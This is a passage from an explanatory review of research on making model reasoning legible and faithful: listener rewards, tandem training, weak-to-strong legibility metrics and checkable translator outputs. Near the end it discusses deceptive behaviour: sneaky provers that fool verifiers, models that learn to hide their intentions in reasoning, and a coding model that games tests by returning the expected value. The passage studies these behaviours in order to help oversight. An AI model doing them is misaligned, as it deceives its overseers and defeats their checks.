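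A developer can also reward reasoning for being useful to other models. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gave each shortened trace to three different "listener" models to finish. The original model earned a point each time a listener reached the same answer it had, whether or not that answer was right.

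They measured faithfulness partly by putting a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is Option A". If the model then changed its answer, they checked whether it mentioned the hint as the reason. For legibility, another model rated how easy each trace was to follow. These are the averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Admitted using the hint | Legibility score |
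|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Matching listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| Listeners, then separate training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Traces were least legible after training for correctness alone and most legible after training only to match the listeners. The differences were small, and legibility scores averaged above 90 under every method, so no method produced anything like the gibberish in the 2024 experiment.

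When the researchers added the two rewards together, the correctness part stopped rising during training, and accuracy ended below where it had started. They did better by training the model with the listeners first, then teaching it right answers in a separate stage that didn't score the trace. This kept nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training and most of the improvement in faithfulness. Separating the two goals had also helped with the solver and translator.

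Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning trace at a random point and rewarded the model if a smaller model could continue from there to the correct answer. They gave this reward ten times the weight of the reward for the model's own answer. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary RLVR on all four mathematics tests, rising from 76.2% to 77.0% on MATH-500 and from 89.4% to 92.0% on GSM8K. The model also needed about 2.5 times fewer training steps to match RLVR on MATH-500, though each step took more computation because the smaller model also had to generate text.

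In tandem training, the weaker model helps write the solution. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) introduced this method for language models. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained one of two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. A coin toss decided which copy wrote each word. The trained copy earned a reward if the joint solution reached the right answer, so it had to write in a way that the untrained copy could continue.

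The researchers compared the tandem model with a model trained alone, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. The tandem model solved 54.9% of the problems by itself and 54.7% when alternating lines with the untrained copy. The other model's score fell from 55.6% to 52.4%. The tandem model's 2.3-point lead when alternating lines is about as large as the uncertainty in each score, but it was ahead on all four test sets.

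The training also affected the style of the solutions. The model trained alone began to overuse headings, bold labels and horizontal lines, while the tandem model overused phrases that connect one step to the next. Headings make a solution look organised, but connecting phrases are probably more helpful to a partner who has to write the next line.

Jiao and colleagues warn that a successful handover doesn't prove that the weaker model understood the reasoning. The weaker model might have corrected a mistake or solved part of the problem itself. None of these methods includes a sneaky prover. A clear argument for a wrong answer can lead listeners to that answer, and Sivakumaran and colleagues' method would reward it. Rewarding only right answers avoids rewarding such arguments, but it doesn't teach any model to spot a wrong answer.

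### Four ways to measure legibility

Instead of training models, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 existing ones. They collected about 84,000 traces on mathematics, science and logic questions. They then gave the beginnings of successful traces to two much weaker models and recorded how often those models could reach the right answer. The score, which they call transfer utility, is the weaker models' average accuracy over all the places where the trace might end. These are six of the 12 models:

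| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |

The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and this score, so more accurate models tended to help less. The correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the overall ranks of the 12 models, and Kimi and R1 were both fairly accurate and very helpful. There may be a slight trade-off between accuracy and legibility, but this is poor evidence that it is unavoidable.

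In mathematics, helpful traces were also easier for a weak model to grade. Phi-3-Mini, one of the two weaker models, judged whether complete traces were correct. Its score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of wrong traces it caught with the share of its warnings that were justified. On traces with natural mistakes, Phi scored 0.85 for R1, 0.80 for Kimi and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate-level science questions, transfer utility no longer predicted how well the monitors did once the researchers accounted for length. A weak model can recheck a calculation, but it can't determine from a clear trace alone whether a claim about chemistry is true.

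Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reward models already favour legible traces. They used problems that all 12 models had solved, so that correctness couldn't affect the comparison. The scores from two ordinary reward models and one process reward model had almost no correlation with transfer utility (−0.09 to −0.05). A developer who uses such a reward model is therefore unlikely to get more useful traces, though all three were small and newer ones may differ.

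Researchers use the word "legible" for several different things:

| Measure | A high result means | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts under a time limit | People can tell right solutions from wrong ones | Faults that would fool people with more time too |
| A model's rating of readability | The text is easy to follow | Whether the reasoning is right |
| A weaker model's success in continuing | The steps help with solving the problem | Whether a reader would notice a wrong step |
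| How well a weaker model predicts each word | The language is familiar | Whether the steps make sense |

Sivakumaran and colleagues took their readability rubric from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The rubric counts a trace as legible even if its reasoning is confused or uninformative about the answer. The measures can also conflict. Longer traces generally helped Roytburg and colleagues' weak models more, but someone with 45 seconds would prefer a short one. Of the four measures, only people's verdicts directly test whether a reader can reject a wrong solution.

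### Which readers benefit

A solution that one verifier can check may still be hard for another reader to check. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people. But when they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, with no separate roles, the verifier became harder to fool while people's accuracy didn't clearly improve. This result comes from the flawed pilot, so it only suggests that making a verifier harder to fool may not help people judge solutions.

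One reply is to train with several different readers. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that replacing their three listeners with three copies of the model kept the accuracy but lost much of the gain in faithfulness. With one randomly chosen listener, nearly all the gains disappeared. Presumably a model can learn one reader's habits more easily than it can suit three different readers at once. Jiao and colleagues used only a copy of the original model as the partner and suggest trying a varied group next. They also want partners that match particular levels of human skill, but say that no good models of that kind exist yet.

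Roytburg and colleagues' rankings hardly changed when they switched to a different weak model, which is encouraging, but all their weak readers were language models. Of the training methods here, only the 2024 game has been tested with people, on problems that most adults could solve for themselves.

### When the solver is much stronger than the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation. Training became unstable, and the solutions stopped making sense. For a question about the age of a girl's father, the prover wrote a long series of promises to introduce useful notation, then a sum of money and the answer 385. The correct answer was 45. The verifier was apparently too weak to tell whether a solution was right.

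A verifier as large as the prover failed too. It didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a similar model can easily predict its mistakes. The researchers couldn't rule out that different training settings would have fixed both failures. If the pattern is real, the verifier has to grow along with the prover. Developers can build larger verifiers, but people will then depend on judgments they may be unable to check.

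Another possible response is to let the verifier ask questions. In the theory of interactive proofs, a weak verifier can check far more by questioning the prover than by reading a single argument. Kirchner and colleagues expect questions to make the training much more efficient, but their game had only one turn. A trained verifier also makes mistakes when it reads the answers, whereas the classical results assume that it doesn't.

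The shortage of known answers might be easier to fix, at least in mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, verifiers trained on Lean's labels beat verifiers trained on human step labels on four of five tests. Lean's labels could therefore replace known final answers for proofs that people find too hard to mark. The two kinds of label were for different proofs, though, so the choice of proofs may account for some of the improvement.

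Developers can also ask for something that a program can check exactly, however strong the solver is. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses under this requirement without extra training. It used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver sees a few examples of how a coloured grid changes and must apply the same rule to a new grid. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 puzzles when it could give the new grid directly. When it had to write a program that produced the grid, it solved 68 with the best method.

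Of the 28 puzzles that the model solved only without programs, 27 had at least one program that passed the check by reproducing every example but failed on the new grid. Programs that failed the check almost never got the new grid right, so failing was strong evidence against a program. Passing was weaker evidence for one, since the researchers found passing programs for 106 puzzles but the best method solved at most 68. A few examples often fit several rules, and even an exact check against them doesn't show which rule the puzzle's author meant.

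The loss in accuracy is somewhat uncertain because the model had more attempts when it gave answers directly. The model also solved seven puzzles only when it wrote programs. Still, the result shows a limit of the solver-and-translator approach. A model may find a right answer without being able to put a correct reason for it into checkable form.

### Final solutions and private reasoning

All the methods in this section reward legibility, but they apply the reward to different texts. Kim and Lee trained only the final solution that a reader sees. The listener and tandem methods trained the reasoning itself. In the original game, the solution and the reasoning were the same text. The main objections apply to these texts differently:

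| Objection | Final solution by a separate translator | The model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy may fall | Hardly, because the solver stays as it was | Yes, though some methods lost little or nothing |
| The text may not show how the model found the answer | Yes, and the training does nothing to prevent it | Yes, but rewards for usable steps may help |
| The model may learn to hide its intentions | Little direct pressure on the solver | Yes, especially if a grader rewards how the reasoning looks |
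| A wrong solution may fool the verifier | Yes | Yes, if a verifier scores it |

The argument for leaving reasoning untrained applies to the third row. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on the reasoning may make a model more likely to hide its intentions, and they give this as a reason to train a translator instead. If one model writes both the reasoning and the solution, rewarding clear solutions can also affect the reasoning, but training a translator with its own weights leaves the solver unchanged.

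Rewards for useful reasoning are also less worrying than penalties for suspicious words. Suppose a programming model returns 7 every time because the tests expect 7. If it writes this plan down, a listener can easily reach the same answer, so rewarding the model for the listener's success gives it no incentive to leave the plan out. Sivakumaran and colleagues' results on hints fit this argument, because the model more often acknowledged what had influenced it. But a listener needs only enough information to reach the answer, so a model could keep every useful step and omit a motive that didn't affect the result.

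A sound argument from the translator shows that the answer is right, even if the solver reached it another way, but it may not show whether the solver cheated. For the solver that always returns 7, a translator could write a tidy explanation that never mentions the tests, so an overseer looking for cheating would still have to read the solver's original trace.
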